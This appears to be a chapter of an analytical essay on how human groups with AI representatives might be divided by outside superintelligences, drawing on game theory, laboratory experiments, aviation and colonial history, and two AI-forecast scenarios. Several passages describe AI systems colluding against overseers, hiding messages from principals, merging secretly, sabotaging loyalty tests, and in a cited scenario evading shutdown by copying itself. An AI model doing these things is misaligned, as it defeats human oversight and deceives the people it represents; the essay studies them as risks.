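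Spier and Che find that plaintiffs do worse when there are more of them and when the offers come one after another. The settlements save money on litigation but weaken the plaintiffs' claims. An outsider could use the same tactic against human groups that share the cost of monitoring it or defending themselves against it. By settling with one group, it could leave the others unable to afford their defence.

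### Taking from one group at a time

An outsider may also take what it wants from one group if it can persuade the others not to intervene. The political scientist Barry Weingast modelled this in *The Political Foundations of Democracy and the Rule of Law* (1997), using a ruler who can violate the rights of either of two groups of citizens. The ruler fails if both groups resist, but if only one does, the violation succeeds and that group ends up worse off than if it had not resisted.

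Suppose the ruler takes 6 units from group B and gives 2 of them to group A, and each group loses 1 unit if it resists. Helping B recover its units would leave A 3 units worse off, because A would lose the 2 it received and 1 more by resisting. B cannot win alone, so both give in. A might still resist if it expected to be the next victim and to need B's help, but the groups could disagree about which acts deserve resistance. Weingast argues that a constitution can help by setting clear limits, so that both groups know when to act together. Human groups could put a similar limit in their representatives' mandates, such as a ban on accepting anything the outsider had taken from another group.

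A group may also stay out because it doesn't know it is in danger. Che, Huang and Lim (2026), in *First They Came for the Others*, model an attacker that privately knows how much it would gain from each of two victims. Everyone knows that the first victim is the more attractive target. The second sees whether the first resists before deciding whether to help him. If she knew she was next, she would help, and the first victim would fight because he expected her to. The attacker can take both in turn only if the second victim thinks the first attack may have a purpose that doesn't concern her.

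For example, suppose each victim loses 10 units if she is conquered and 2 units if she fights, whether or not she wins. The attacker has a 90 per cent chance of beating one defender but only a 30 per cent chance of beating two. On average, a victim then loses 11 units by fighting alone, 10 by surrendering and 5 by fighting alongside the other. If the second victim stays out, she loses 10 units only if she is attacked next, so she joins only if she thinks the chance of that is more than one half.

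The second victim's estimate depends on how much an attack costs. Suppose the attacker's possible gain from each victim lies between 0 and 1, and every combination in which the first victim is worth at least as much as the second is equally likely. If the first victim expects no help and surrenders, the attacker strikes him whenever he is worth more than the cost c. Given that he strikes, the chance that the second victim is also worth attacking is (1 − c)/(1 + c). When c is 0.2, this chance is two thirds, so the second victim joins and the plan fails, but when c is 0.5, it is one third, so she stays out and the first victim surrenders.

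Higher costs of aggression can therefore make victims easier to divide. When attacking is very costly, an attacker that targets one country seems likely to have a special reason for choosing it. Costs still deter some attacks, and when c is 0.5 there is a second equilibrium in which the attacker leaves both victims alone because it knows they would fight together.

Treaties can make joint resistance more or less likely. Che and colleagues find that a collective-defence treaty penalises staying out of the fight, whereas a neutrality or non-aggression pact may reassure the second victim and leave the first exposed. An outside superintelligence could sign non-aggression pacts with nine human groups before moving against the tenth. Representatives able to read its code might discover its plans, and in this model that knowledge would be enough to make the groups resist together. Such knowledge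 would not help the three groups asked to approve the orbital mirrors, because they already know everything about the offer.

### What happened in the laboratory

Companies usually negotiate privately, so it is hard to tell why a buyer accepted a harmful contract. Landeo argues that experiments can help show why, because researchers can change one condition at a time. In *Naked Exclusion*, Landeo and Spier (2009) turned the theory of exclusive contracts into a game between a seller and buyers. The experiment varied whether the seller had to offer all the buyers the same payment or could offer them different amounts, and whether the buyers could exchange non-binding messages before deciding.

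When sellers had to make equal offers, communication among the buyers made exclusion less likely and led sellers to offer more. Among buyers who could talk, exclusion was more common when sellers could treat them differently. Landeo and Spier also saw more divide-and-conquer offers when buyers could communicate. Talking helps buyers who face equal offers refuse together, but it does less to stop a buyer from accepting an offer worth more than refusing.

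Secrecy had mixed effects. Landeo and Spier found that secret offers weakened the seller, but in *Naked Exclusion*, Boone, Müller and Suetens found that unequal offers increased exclusion only when the seller could make them secretly and one after another. The two experiments differ in design, so they don't settle whether human groups should insist on public offers. They better support a rule requiring an outsider to offer every group the same terms. In the three-group example, such a rule would stop the outsider from buying two signatures for 10.5 units each while offering the third group nothing. It would allow the offer of 0.1 units to everyone, so the groups would still need to coordinate.

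A rival of the outsider might help them do so. Landeo and Spier (2012), in *Exclusive Dealing and Market Foreclosure*, added a participant who played the new seller that the contracts would keep out. Buyers coordinated better on letting the new seller in when they could communicate with it. Another superintelligence that would lose from an exclusive deal might likewise warn human groups against signing, though for its own purposes.

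Cason and Mui (2007), in *Communication and Coordination in the Laboratory Collective Resistance Game*, tested a problem much like Weingast's. A leader could take from the other participants, who then decided whether to resist. They could send one another non-binding messages about their intentions. In theory, purely self-interested players gain nothing from such messages in a game played only once, but leaders left everyone alone more often when the others could communicate. When leaders could read the messages, participants wrote different things, and leaders used the messages to choose whom to target. If human groups coordinate over a channel the outsider can monitor, the outsider might therefore learn which group is least likely to resist.

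In a later experiment, reported in *Rich Communication, Social Motivations, and Coordinated Resistance against Divide-and-Conquer* (Cason and Mui, 2015), the leader could buy support by taking from a victim and sharing the proceeds with a beneficiary. Successful joint resistance rose from 15 per cent when the victim and beneficiary could communicate only in a restricted way to 58 per cent when they could write freely. *Coordinating Resistance through Communication and Repeated Interaction* (Cason and Mui, 2012) found that repeated play alone did not deter leaders from dividing the others. It also found that the message from the beneficiary was critical, since the beneficiary has to give something up to resist, while the victim has an obvious reason to promise resistance.

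These results may not carry over to AI representatives. People in a laboratory may help a stranger because they dislike unfairness or want to keep their word, but a representative aligned only to its own nation might have neither motive. It might also be able to make binding promises, which the participants couldn't.

### Open skies

The political scientist Sophie Meunier examines a real case from air travel in *Trading Voices* (2005), her study of the European Union as a negotiator. Governments decide by treaty which airlines may fly between their countries. In the 1990s, the United States offered European states "open skies" agreements that let airlines choose their own transatlantic routes and fares. The European Commission wanted to negotiate for all the member states, but most governments preferred to keep that power.

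The United States signed aviation agreements with the Netherlands in 1992, six other small member states in 1995 and Germany in 1996. The Dutch had few passengers but a large airport at Amsterdam. Their agreement helped the Dutch airline KLM and its American partner, Northwest, attract travellers who might otherwise have changed planes in Frankfurt, Paris or London. Each new agreement therefore made it more expensive for neighbouring states to hold out. Several of Germany's neighbours had already signed, so Germany stood to lose traffic if it refused.

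The terms favoured American airlines, which gained access to a growing number of European countries and could carry passengers between some of them. A European airline could normally fly under its government's agreement only from its own country, and it gained no right to fly between American cities. If European governments had negotiated together, they could have offered access to the whole European market in return for similar access to the American one, and withheld it otherwise.

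In November 2002, the European Court of Justice ruled against eight member states. It held that parts of their agreements covered matters under the European Community's authority, including the fares American airlines could charge on routes within Europe. It also held that limiting the benefits to a country's own airlines discriminated against airlines from other member states. The governments then authorised the Commission to negotiate a joint agreement, which the two sides signed in 2007.

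The joint agreement allowed any EU airline to fly to the United States from any EU country, which the separate deals had not allowed. It also ended the rule that only two American airlines could fly to London's Heathrow airport, a concession the United States had long wanted from Britain. Europeans still didn't get the right to carry passengers between American cities or to take control of American airlines. By the time they bargained together, most member states had already given the United States what it wanted from them.

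The case is weaker evidence of harm than the three-group example. The Dutch gained from signing early, and many passengers probably benefited from lower fares, even if rival airlines lost business. European governments do seem to have lost bargaining power through the separate deals. They regained some because a court with authority over all of them ruled that they could not keep negotiating separately, but human groups facing an outside superintelligence have no such court.

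### When division or rivalry helps the weak

Division doesn't always help the stronger side. Cunningham's *Divide and Conquer or Divide and Concede* (2011) compared how states respond to self-determination movements, which seek more autonomy or independence. Divided movements received concessions at a much higher rate than united ones, and the more divided a movement was, the more likely it was to receive some. A state may find it easier to satisfy one faction than a whole movement. However, concessions to united movements appear to work better, and a higher rate of concessions doesn't mean each one is worth much.

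The weak may also gain when several strong parties compete for them. *Some economics of artificial super intelligence* (Thompson, 2025) models superintelligences that care nothing for human welfare and are too strong for any government to punish. Each controls an area where humans produce something it wants, such as zinc. It can seize everything at once or "skim" by taking less so that people stay. If it seizes everything, the humans move some of their productive capacity to a rival's area and never return.

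Suppose the superintelligence gains 10 units by seizing everything now and 2 in each later period after people have left, or 6 in every period if it skims. Let δ, a number between 0 and 1, be the value it places on a unit in the next period compared with one now. It prefers to skim if

6/(1 − δ) ≥ 10 + 2δ/(1 − δ),

which is true when δ is at least 0.5. Thompson expects a superintelligence to be patient enough to meet such a condition, because it can back itself up and expects to exist for a very long time. The humans still lose something in every period, but much less than if it seized everything.

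This gives separate representatives an advantage that the three-group example leaves out. A group able to leave can seek better terms from a rival without waiting for every other group to agree. The advantage is smaller for groups whose wealth is in land, minerals or other things they can't move. A superintelligence could treat mobile groups well and seize everything from the others, so competition would protect only some of humanity. Thompson's model doesn't cover this possibility, because its humans respond to a seizure as one player.

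The model also assumes that a rival will take less from the newcomers than their present ruler would. Thompson recognises that people gain nothing by switching rulers if the superintelligences collude. In that case, he argues instead that a ruler with no competitors would still leave people enough to keep producing, because it expects to tax them in future. This requires the ruler to be just as patient, since the condition has the same form as before. Both arguments fail if the superintelligence needs fewer resources to get the zinc without humans.

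### Tribes between empires

Writers who doubt that humans could profit from rivalry among superintelligences tell the story of a tribe caught between two industrial nations that hate each other and both want its land. The tribe knows where the resources are, so it offers to guide one nation to them and lead the other into a trap, in return for protection and a share of the gains.

The tribe's offer is good at first. But the two nations know each other's history and habits, and they often meet without the tribe. At one such meeting, one nation hints at the offer to gain an advantage in another quarrel. The other becomes suspicious, which makes the trap less likely to work and the offer less valuable. Eventually both nations know what the tribe has been planning, and the threatened nation makes a counter-offer that the tribe can't match. The two nations settle their differences at the tribe's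 expense, though neither is loyal to the other.

A representative could keep up with these talks, but it would still lose if another outsider could offer an outsider allied with humans more to leave than humans could offer that ally to stay.

One critic of the story objected that colonisation did not work this way. European powers fought one another for territory, and native nations chose sides. The critic argued that the fortunes of the colonised varied widely and that their choice of ally probably mattered, but did not claim that they generally ended up better off. The Cherokee, in the critic's example, fared much better than the Pequot or the Susquehannock. Writers who expect superintelligences to cooperate against humans point out that European powers fought constantly and still divided much of Africa and Asia among themselves.

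The historian Richard White's *The Roots of Dependency* (1983) includes a detailed test case, the history of the Choctaw, who lived mainly in what is now Mississippi. In the first half of the eighteenth century, their territory lay between French Louisiana and the British colonies to the east. The French needed Choctaw warriors to protect Louisiana, so they gave Choctaw chiefs regular presents to keep the alliance. British traders could usually offer more goods at lower prices. The Choctaw used the option of turning to one side to get better treatment from the other, and for decades this helped them keep their land and independence.

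France and Britain had far more contact with each other than with the Choctaw, yet they did not agree to exploit the Choctaw together, which contradicts part of the story of the tribe. Each valued the Choctaw as allies against the other.

The competition also divided the Choctaw. In the 1740s, the war leader Red Shoe sought trade with the British, and in 1746 his followers killed three French traders. The French demanded his death and offered rewards to Choctaw who would act against him. One of them killed him in 1747, and the Choctaw then fought a civil war until 1750. The French could turn villages against each other because different chiefs had their own ties to the two empires.

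The Choctaw lost most of their bargaining power when France gave up its territory on the North American mainland after the Seven Years' War ended in 1763. Rivalry between Spain and the United States later restored some of that power, but the rivalry ended too, and in 1830 the Choctaw signed away the last of their land in Mississippi. Their leverage had depended on a rivalry between empires that the Choctaw could not sustain themselves. Outside superintelligences might end such a rivalry much sooner, since they could agree to build a joint successor that pursued a weighted mixture of their goals.

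## Whether representatives of rival groups would act together

Separate offers can divide human groups only if the groups answer them separately. If the groups' representatives promised to accept or refuse agreements together, humanity could send many representatives and still bargain as one party. One argument is that they would do this even if nobody arranged it, because superintelligences are good at cooperating.

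### The argument from symmetry

The argument turns Yudkowsky's reason for expecting humans to be shut out into a reason for hope. It has three premises:

1. Superintelligences with different goals can make binding agreements with one another.
2. The representatives of rival human groups are superintelligences with different goals.
3. Those representatives share an interest in human survival, which outside superintelligences lack.

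If 20 outsiders with nothing in common can form a coalition, ten representatives who all want humans to live should find it even easier, so they would form a bloc.

A version of this appears in the comments under *A Common-Sense Case For Mutually-Misaligned AGIs Allying Against Humans*, Thane Ruthenis's post about the tribe between two industrial nations. One commenter thought Ruthenis had ignored the best case for optimism. The commenter argued that misaligned systems seek power for themselves, so they are in conflict with each other as well as with humans. Systems that are partly aligned to humanity could gather around humanity's interests, which would be their Schelling point, an option that parties converge on because it stands out. The misaligned systems might then form a rival coalition out of necessity.

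The commenter compared this to the Second World War, in which the democracies shared a commitment to their citizens while the Axis powers were united only by need. The Soviet Union fits the comparison badly. It cooperated with Germany from 1939, fought beside Britain and the United States from 1941, and became their rival soon after the victory. The threat it faced explains those changes better than its values do. The commenter also had in mind systems partly aligned to humanity in general, but a representative could be perfectly aligned to one nation and place no value on anyone outside it.

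### Drexler and Yudkowsky on collusion

The first premise is disputed. Drexler thinks people can stop AI systems from conspiring, using safeguards that include diverse AI critics and systems without memory. Only one critic has to report a fault for people to learn of it. Suppose 20 systems check a design, and each has a 90 per cent chance of keeping quiet about a hidden fault. If they decide independently, the chance that all 20 keep quiet is 0.9²⁰, or about 12 per cent.

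Yudkowsky rejected the assumption of independence in an exchange with Drexler on LessWrong. He argued that if 20 entities much smarter than their supervisors can all do better by cooperating, it is hubris to think the supervisors can make them betray each other. Each entity, he suggested, might imagine a range of possible partners and cooperate if enough of them seemed likely to do the same. He answered the demand for something like a theorem by saying there would be no formal proof, since some possible set of 20 superintelligences must include a traitor.

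He accepted that people might keep fairly weak systems from cooperating, but asked what those systems could do to prevent stronger ones from destroying the world six months later. Drexler answered that the weaker systems could help people plan, design and test strong defences in advance, which would limit the effect of any plot by stronger systems.

Drexler may be right about the systems he describes, but representatives would be a different kind of system. A negotiator needs to remember what the other side offered last week, understand the whole situation and care about the distant future. People who build representatives would have to give them the traits that Drexler would remove to prevent collusion.

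### Finding a partner outside the bloc

If Yudkowsky is right that superintelligences can bind themselves to each other, a representative could bind itself to an outsider as easily as to another representative.

Ruthenis describes one way superintelligences might cooperate without communicating. For any goal and situation some decision is best, so systems that reason well will reason alike. Each can then predict the others by examining its own reasoning. In the post's analogy, the police question three criminals separately. Two know each other well and invent the same alibi, while the third tells a different story and gives himself away. Humans are like the third criminal. An AI representative could coordinate this way with outside superintelligences as well as with other representatives, so the method gives it no reason to prefer other representatives as partners.

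A game with three players shows why this matters. Human groups A and B each have a representative, and they bargain with one outsider over 100 units of energy. Any two of the three can take all 100 and leave the third with nothing. The two representatives begin by forming a bloc and taking 50 units each. The bargaining could then go like this:

| Who proposes | A gets | B gets | Outsider gets |
|---|---|---|---|
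| The two representatives | 50 | 50 | 0 |
| The outsider, to A | 60 | 0 | 40 |
| B, to the outsider | 0 | 45 | 55 |
| A, to B | 50 | 50 | 0 |

Each proposal leaves both of its signatories better off than the one before did, and the fourth returns the players to where they started. No other division would have stopped the cycle. In any division, at least one player gets something, so the other two have less than 100 units between them and could both gain by splitting all 100 between themselves. In game theory, the core is the set of divisions that no group of players can improve on by acting alone, and in this game the core is empty.

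No stable division exists, so more intelligent players could not find one either. Binding agreements would end the cycle, but only by making the first deal permanent. If every pair were equally likely to sign first, the human bloc would form only one time in three. Human groups could improve those odds by binding their representatives to each other before the outsider made an offer.

Some concern for each other's groups would not stop the outsider from winning over one representative. Suppose each representative values a unit for the other group at 0.8 of a unit for its own. A's representative then values the even split at 50 + 0.8 × 50 = 90 units, so the outsider can offer A 91, keep 9 and leave B with nothing. In general, if each representative values a unit for the other group at s, the outsider must offer A more than 50 + 50s. This is less than 100 whenever s is below 1, so the outsider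 can always beat the even split unless each representative cares about the other group as much as its own. Greater concern for the other group does leave the outsider with less, because it must offer A more.

A shared interest in survival is similarly limited, because it protects only the resources needed for survival. Suppose 30 of the 100 units are necessary to keep both populations alive, and both representatives refuse any agreement that takes any of them away. Those 30 units are safe because every possible pair of players includes at least one representative. The players can still fight over the other 70 as before. With two outsiders and one representative, even the 30 units would be at risk, since the outsiders could form a pair without the representative.

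The representatives may also share less of an interest than the symmetry argument assumes. An outsider that threatens everybody gives all the representatives the same reason to resist. If the outsider credibly promises to spare one nation, that nation's representative loses that reason, unless its principal also told it to protect other people.

### Almost aligned, with a bad result

Two representatives may end up with a bad outcome even when their goals hardly differ. Conitzer (2024), in *Game Theory and Social Choice for Cooperative AI*, describes a game in which two AI agents each pick a number. Both agents' goals match humanity's almost exactly, but in slightly different ways. The game's only equilibrium is terrible for both agents and for humanity.

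In a game that works the same way, the representatives of two states each choose how many units, from 0 to 100, their state will contribute to a common defence. The defence is only as strong as the smaller contribution, so that number is humanity's result. Each representative values the outcome at that number, plus 2 if its state contributed less than the other and minus 2 if its state contributed more.

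If both choose 100, each scores 100. If one then cuts its contribution to 99, humanity's result falls to 99, but that representative scores 101 and the other scores 97. The other can raise its score to 100 by cutting its own contribution to 98. Each has a reason to keep undercutting the other until both contribute nothing, which is the only point where neither can gain by changing its own number. Humanity then gets 0 instead of 100, even though neither representative's score differed from humanity's result by more than 2 at any step.

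Conitzer points out that standard reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error to increase its own reward, would lead both agents to the bad outcome. A binding agreement would prevent this, because both prefer 100 each to nothing. The example is therefore a reason not to rely on good intentions, but it is not an argument against a bloc whose members can sign enforceable contracts. Such a bloc must still decide what its contracts should contain.

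### Choosing among good agreements

Superintelligent bargainers might agree that a deal is better than a war and still fail to choose a deal. The Center on Long-Term Risk, which researches conflict between AI systems, argues in *Coordination challenges for preventing AI conflict* that a superintelligent Kennedy and a superintelligent Khrushchev could not have been sure of resolving the Cuban Missile Crisis. This is because there may be many efficient agreements, in which nobody can do better without somebody else doing worse, and each side will prefer a different one. Skill at bargaining helps both sides find these agreements but doesn't settle which to choose.

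Suppose the representatives of A and B can adopt one of two plans for mining the asteroids. One plan gives A 6 units and B 2, while the other gives each of them 3. Without a plan, both get nothing. A's representative favours the plan with the largest total, and B's favours the most equal plan. Both rules are reasonable, but if each representative has committed to refusing any plan its rule rejects, A and B get nothing, although both would have preferred either plan.

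A commitment to refuse unfair offers can be sensible, since a system known to have one is harder to exploit. A representative might acquire one during training, or by imitating people who refuse such offers. Its developers might also build one in, hoping to commit before their rivals do. Bargaining can also fail because the two sides hold different beliefs. If one side means a threat and the other thinks it is a bluff, they may end up in a war that neither wanted.

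If the representatives tried to agree on a rule before discussing plans, they would face the same disagreement again, because each rule favours one of them. The centre calls this "incompatibility problems all the way down". It accepts that reasonable systems might negotiate a rule that both can tolerate, but sees no guarantee that training will produce such systems.

The problem is likely to be worse for systems that different developers build separately. Systems trained together lose reward whenever they fail to agree, so they tend to learn compatible habits. The centre compares this with differences between societies in the ultimatum game, in which one person proposes how to divide some money and the other can refuse, leaving both with nothing. Average offers were typically 42 to 48 per cent among Western university students, but ranged from 25 to 57 per cent across fifteen small-scale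 societies. People also seem to cooperate less with members of other cultures than with members of their own, though the centre treats this as weak evidence because distrust of strangers could explain it.

Rival governments would probably build their representatives in secret, which is close to the worst case for getting them to act together. Outside superintelligences may have the same trouble acting together, especially if they also come from separate developers. The selection problem therefore weakens both the claim that humanity's representatives would automatically form a bloc and the claim that outside superintelligences would automatically form a coalition against humans.

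The centre thinks today's developers are better placed to solve this problem than the systems they will build. Developers don't yet know which rule will favour them, so they have less to quarrel about, and the value of avoiding a catastrophe is obvious to all of them. They could make their systems compatible, for instance by coordinating training, or build one joint system. If every developer took part in a joint system, no AI systems would have to bargain with each other. The centre thinks a joint system seems better for the world, but it sees at least weak reasons for developers to prefer separate ones.

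### How many representatives could become one

AI systems might also create a joint system themselves. The computer engineer Wei Dai suggested this in *trade or merge?* (2008), a post to a mailing list about superintelligence. Dai starts with two companies that want to cooperate. If they trade, they have to haggle, enforce contracts and accept that some good deals will fail because each side hides information. A merger avoids some of these problems, but makes it harder to ensure that the people running the company serve its owners. Dai thought merging might be much more attractive to two AI systems, which could create a third to act for both.

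*Strategic implications of AIs' ability to coordinate at low cost*, a later post by Dai, describes merging as a combination of utility functions. A utility function gives each possible outcome a number that measures how much a system values it. If n systems have utility functions U₁ to Uₙ, their successor could maximise

w₁U₁ + w₂U₂ + … + wₙUₙ,

where the weights w₁ to wₙ determine how much each original system's goals count.

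The founders must first agree on the weights, which brings back the problem of choosing among efficient agreements. They also need to express their values precisely enough to combine them, and to check that the successor has the values they agreed on. Ruthenis admits that each founder might try to sabotage the successor in its own favour, but expects superintelligences to manage, since humans sometimes manage comparable projects such as treaties. A participant in an online discussion suggested building the successor in a place that all the founders can watch and gradually transferring resources to it, after which the founders shut down. If the process is well designed, any founder that cheats helps its opponents.

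A weighted sum may not be enough if the founders disagree about facts. Dai (2008), in *Bayesian rationality vs. voluntary mergers*, points out that two systems that are rational by the standards of decision theory may refuse to merge into a third such system, yet agree to merge into an "irrational" one. For example, suppose representatives A and B both want the same asteroid. A is 90 per cent sure that it contains ice, and B is 90 per cent sure that it doesn't. They could divide it equally, or they could agree that A gets it all if there is ice and B gets it all if there is none. Each expects 0.9 of the asteroid under the second arrangement, so both prefer it.

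A successor that used a single estimate of the chance of ice and gave the founders fixed, equal weights would see no gain in this bet, because exactly one asteroid is available either way. To attract both founders, it has to honour the bet by giving more weight to whichever founder turns out to be right. A human group could therefore lose nearly all its influence because of one bad forecast by its representative, even though the representative would have signed in good faith, expecting to gain.

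Several representatives could merge without their principals deciding that they should. If ten nations each tell their representative to get the best terms it can, the representatives might begin by sharing information about outsiders, then adopt a common procedure for settling disputes, and later move their computing resources into a joint system because it bargains better. Each representative could defend every step to its principal as within its mandate. Humanity would then have a single representative that weights each nation's preferences by its bargaining strength at the time of the merger, a way of combining human preferences that no human group had chosen.

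The principals might not notice their representatives acting together. Ruthenis expects superintelligences to be able to hide messages in small choices of wording or programming style that only another superintelligence would detect. Loyal representatives might also hide a merger if they thought their principals would foolishly object.

The formula is not restricted to the human side. A representative that found an outsider's terms better could merge with the outsider instead, and the successor would pursue a mixture of their goals. An ordinary separate deal leaves each human group with its own representative, but after such a merger one group would have only a share in a system that also served an outsider, and no representative of its own to complain through.

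Human control may be the main obstacle to representatives acting together. Dai notes that a system that lets people shut down or change it and its successors seemingly cannot merge with one that doesn't, or one that does so in a different way. If two governments each insisted on being able to switch off their own representative, both would need to be able to switch off a joint successor, so either could disable the other's representation. Such controls make an unauthorised merger harder, but they also make it harder for the representatives to unite against outsiders without these restrictions.

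### Copies of one model

Rival governments might not build their own representatives. Developers can copy a trained system as many times as their computers allow, so ten governments might each get a copy from the same company and train it further. Whether those copies would cooperate depends on their goals.

Two copies of a system that wants to fill the universe with glass beads have the same goal, because neither cares which of them makes the beads. But if a system wants whatever its own principal wants, copies with different principals have different goals, even if their code is identical. Loyal copies will compete wherever their principals compete.

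Copies have advantages as bargainers. They are likely to divide gains by the same rule, which would make it easier to choose among efficient agreements. In the common defence game, each of two identical copies could reason that the other would choose the same number as it does. The best matching choice is 100, so they could avoid the bad equilibrium without a contract. This reasoning is less reliable if each government has trained its copy further, and it doesn't help a system that has learned to consider only its own reward.

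Cooperation among copies could also be a bad sign. If a hidden flaw gave them a common goal of their own, they could pursue it together while claiming to serve different nations. Governments using copies of one model would need to know whether the copies cooperate because it benefits the nations they represent or because of something they learned in their common training.

### Two scenarios

Two near-future stories depict this kind of bargaining in detail. Both are forecasts written as fiction, so they are useful as illustrations but aren't evidence of what AI systems would do.

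*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) has two endings. In the more hopeful one, the leading American company shuts down a misaligned system and builds an aligned successor, Safer-4. China relies on DeepCent-2, which is secretly misaligned. American diplomats warn the Chinese that DeepCent-2 is probably disloyal and offer a way to prove it. Chinese leaders suspect a trick but agree to run some tests on their own computers. DeepCent-2 passes, perhaps because it has sabotaged the tests.

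In the story, DeepCent-2 secretly approaches Safer-4 in July 2028, admits that it cares nothing for China, and asks what Safer-4 will offer. Safer-4 wants to fill the universe with colonies of Americans and their allies. They agree that Safer-4 will get most of the resources in space because its side is stronger, and DeepCent-2 will get the rest. DeepCent-2 will also let Safer-4 replace the Chinese government in return for an extra few per cent.

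Since neither trusts the other, they design a third system, Consensus-1, whose overriding goal is to enforce their agreement. The United States and China replace their chips with new ones that can run only this system. The public and the Chinese government hear only about a decoy peace treaty, while Safer-4 reports the whole discussion to the White House. Around 2030, a bloodless coup that the AI systems have planned for years removes the Chinese government, and elections follow. Countries then join a world government that the United States controls.

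AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) instead starts with several American companies nearly level. The misaligned American system, Agent-4, expects that its makers may soon shut it down, so it lets Chinese hackers steal a copy, which allies with China's leading system, later named Deep-2. For a time the two systems run hundreds of thousands of copies side by side in a kind of merger, so each depends on the other and neither can safely betray it. Later that month the American president orders Agent-4 shut down, and the Chinese company freezes its copies too, but Agent-4 first smuggles itself onto computers around the world.

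Agent-4 then offers its services to dozens of governments, claiming that the United States shut it down for refusing to serve American dominance. More than a dozen countries, including Russia, India and Brazil, start to use it. The United States offers other governments computing power and access to its own system, Elara-3, which they can adapt to their needs. In the story, these versions of one model have no separate part in the final bargain.

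Agent-4 and Deep-2 eventually contact Elara-3. They would probably lose a war, but they ask for more than their strength justifies because they know Elara-3 wants to avoid the deaths a war would cause. Elara-3, like the people it represents, would rather accept a smaller share than risk losing everything. The three again design a Consensus-1 to enforce their deal. Elara-3 tells the White House about it, while the other two tell their host governments only about an arms control treaty.

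| Scenario | System | Whom it really serves | Share of space |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo and colleagues | Safer-4 | The United States and its allies | Most |
| | DeepCent-2 | Itself | The rest |
| AI Futures Project | Elara-3 | The United States and its allies | 25 per cent |
| | Deep-2 | Itself | 50 per cent |
| | Agent-4 | Itself | 25 per cent |

Each story has only one loyal representative in the final bargain, so neither tests whether two loyal representatives would form a bloc. China and the countries that host Agent-4 believe they have representatives, but they have let outside superintelligences into the bargaining instead. The loyal representative then makes a separate deal with those outsiders. In both stories the deal helps bring down other governments, though many of the people who lived under them may be better off.

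The similar endings are only weak support for each other, because the same group produced both scenarios and the second takes Consensus-1 from the first. The second scenario's author tried an ending without Consensus-1 and another in which Consensus-1 upheld the interests of many nations, but ran into problems with both. The author doesn't know whether the problems came from a lack of imagination or from something real about such bargains.

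The group recommends that governments reach an agreement before AI systems can reach one for them. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that the group's new plan calls for a deal among all major world powers, including a "verified slowdown" by the United States and China. Development would then take perhaps a decade instead of a year, giving human groups more time to decide whether their representatives should be free to bargain separately.

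## Unequal representatives, and people who would have none

In both AI Futures scenarios, the only loyal representative in the final bargain belongs to the United States. The bargaining models mostly give every human group an equally skilled representative. Real groups would probably start with whatever AI systems they own or can access, and ownership of the strongest systems is very uneven.

### Who owns the strongest systems

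The Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index combines scores from a wide range of tests. At the end of November 2026, its leading public model was Claude Fable 5.2, from the American company Anthropic, with 65 points. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* puts the best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, at 47, with models from OpenAI, Google and Meta in between. Artificial Analysis had recently added tests on which Chinese models do slightly worse, which accounts for some of the gap.

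Computing power is even more concentrated. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* estimates that the United States has roughly 16 times as much computing power for AI as China. It attributes Chinese AI development to large technology companies, such as Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, and a handful of start-ups, including DeepSeek and Zhipu. All the developers in these comparisons are companies in the United States or China.

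The other 190 or so countries could use open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. Chinese developers led this field for most of 2026, according to PYMNTS's *Nvidia and Reflection Make Open Models Enterprise-Ready*, though Nvidia and Reflection released American alternatives in October. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measured how long open-weight models took to match proprietary models' scores. In early December, Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind and Amazon's Ergo was 177. Estimates of the Chinese lag are longer, at six to seven months in ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* and up to nine months in Tom's Hardware.

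The lag is only a few months partly because the followers learn from the leaders. They train on the outputs of stronger models, copy proven methods and sometimes steal secrets. ChinaTalk estimates that China would be 13 to 14 months behind if it could not do this. A developer that kept its best system secret could therefore widen its lead. Even a short lag could matter if outside superintelligences settled terms among themselves before the slower groups had a representative that could follow the talks.

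### No representative, a weak one, or one that serves somebody else

Some groups would have no representative. Suppose an outsider wants to mine the seabed around an island state that has no AI developer and too few computers to run a large model. Other countries' representatives approve the project because their own people do not fish there. The island may have a legal right to refuse, but nobody working for it can tell what the mining would do or how much the outsider would pay for its consent.

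Other groups would have weaker representatives than their rivals. Two countries might download the same model, but one might have 16 times the computing power and so could run 16 times as many copies. *Agentic Inequality* (Sharp, Bilgin and colleagues, 2025) treats the number of agents as a source of advantage separate from their quality, because many agents can explore different approaches at once. The benefit shrinks when the agents are very alike, so 16 identical copies would probably not be 16 times as useful as one.

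A group could also live under a government or firm whose representative did not work for the group. Suppose an outsider offers surveillance equipment to a government in return for farmland. The equipment is worth 10 units to the leaders, and the farmland is worth 15 to the population. A representative perfectly aligned to the leaders would accept the deal. Making it more intelligent would not help the population, and might help the leaders find more deals of this kind. The problem can arise outside dictatorships too. Because the leading developers are firms, an American could live in the same country as several of the world's strongest representatives without being represented by any of them.

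### What a weaker agent costs

Researchers have started to measure what people lose when a weaker AI agent negotiates for them. In *The Automated but Risky Game*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) had nine language models haggle over real products, including cars, electronics and houses, each as both buyer and seller. They compared 39 negotiations that every pairing had completed. Weak sellers facing a strong buyer received about 7 to 14 per cent less than a strong seller did. Weak buyers facing a strong seller paid 1 to 2 per cent more than a strong buyer did.

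Weak models also broke their instructions more often. The smallest model in the main comparison, Qwen2.5-7B, exceeded its buyer's budget about 12 per cent of the time, compared with about 0.5 per cent for DeepSeek-V3. A representative that did this would be signing deals outside its mandate. The weakest models in this experiment were already old in 2025, so the size of the losses is weak evidence about current systems.

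Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes a test with real goods. Claude interviewed 69 employees about what they wanted to buy and sell, and then an agent traded for each of them without consulting them again. Anthropic ran four versions of the market at the same time. Everyone had the stronger model, Claude Opus 4.5, in two of them, while in the other two each person had an even chance of getting the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5 instead. For the same item, sellers represented by Opus got $2.68 more on average than those represented by Haiku, and buyers represented by Opus paid $2.45 less, in a market where the median price was $12. One broken bicycle sold to the same buyer for $65 when Opus was the seller's agent and $38 when Haiku was.

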